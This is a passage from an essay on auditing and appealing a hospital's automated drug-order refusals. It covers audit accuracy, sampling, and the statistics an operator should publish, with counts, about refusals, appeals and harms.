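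Audits are a less efficient way to find individual errors than appeals. The hospital corrected 48 errors by reviewing 150 appeals, almost one in three, while the audit found errors in one in ten cases. This fits Shavell's explanation of why legal systems let the losing side start an appeal instead of having the higher court choose cases. The hospital needs both appeals and audits, and if an audit finds a patient who still needs the drug, somebody should release it without waiting for an appeal.

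The 4-point margin holds only if the auditors are always right. If they were only as accurate as the appeal reviewers, they would recognise 80% of the false refusals and wrongly label 10% of the correct ones as false. With a true error rate of 10%, they would report 0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 17%. Knowing how accurate the auditors are, the hospital could estimate the true rate as (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%, but the margin would widen to about 7 points. Auditors should therefore have more time than appeal reviewers and should not know whether anyone appealed. The hospital can test the auditors' accuracy by mixing in cases that a specialist panel has already decided.

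A simple random sample may also miss rare kinds of refusal. If the verifier left only 100 of the 2,000 orders undecided, about ten would be in the sample, too few to say much about them. The hospital could instead audit 50 of the undecided orders and 150 of the others, then weight the results by how common each kind is.

### What an operator should publish

KFF's review of the 2025 insurance data shows how published figures can mislead. Insurers had to give percentages without counts, so an insurer that reported approving 0% of appeals might have rejected them all or received none. They didn't have to give reasons for reversals, and average response times didn't reveal how often decisions were late. A hospital could avoid these problems by publishing the following figures every year, with counts as well as percentages:

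- actions checked and refused, with refuted and undecided actions listed separately;
- affected people notified of a refusal, and how soon;
- appeals by patients, doctors and groups, including those withdrawn, rejected without review or still open;
- reversals, with defaults and cases won on new evidence listed separately, and how many led to the person getting what they had asked for;
- the median time to decision, the time within which reviewers decided 90% of appeals, and how many decisions came too late to help;
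- errors by ground, such as wrong facts, a faulty translation, the world model or the specification;
- the audited rate of false refusals, its margin of error, and the estimated share that appeals corrected;
- harm from false refusals, including delays before a successful appeal;
- harm from wrongly granted appeals, and how long the hospital followed up each release.

Regulators shouldn't set a target for the number of appeals or the reversal rate alone. A hospital could reduce appeals by hiding the phone number, and lower the reversal rate by telling its pharmacists to uphold more refusals.

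The estimate of harm from wrongly granted appeals will be the least certain, because even 57 releases without harm would show only that the risk per release is probably below about 5%. Ten similar hospitals using the same definitions could combine their results and, if no patient was harmed, lower that limit to about 0.5%.
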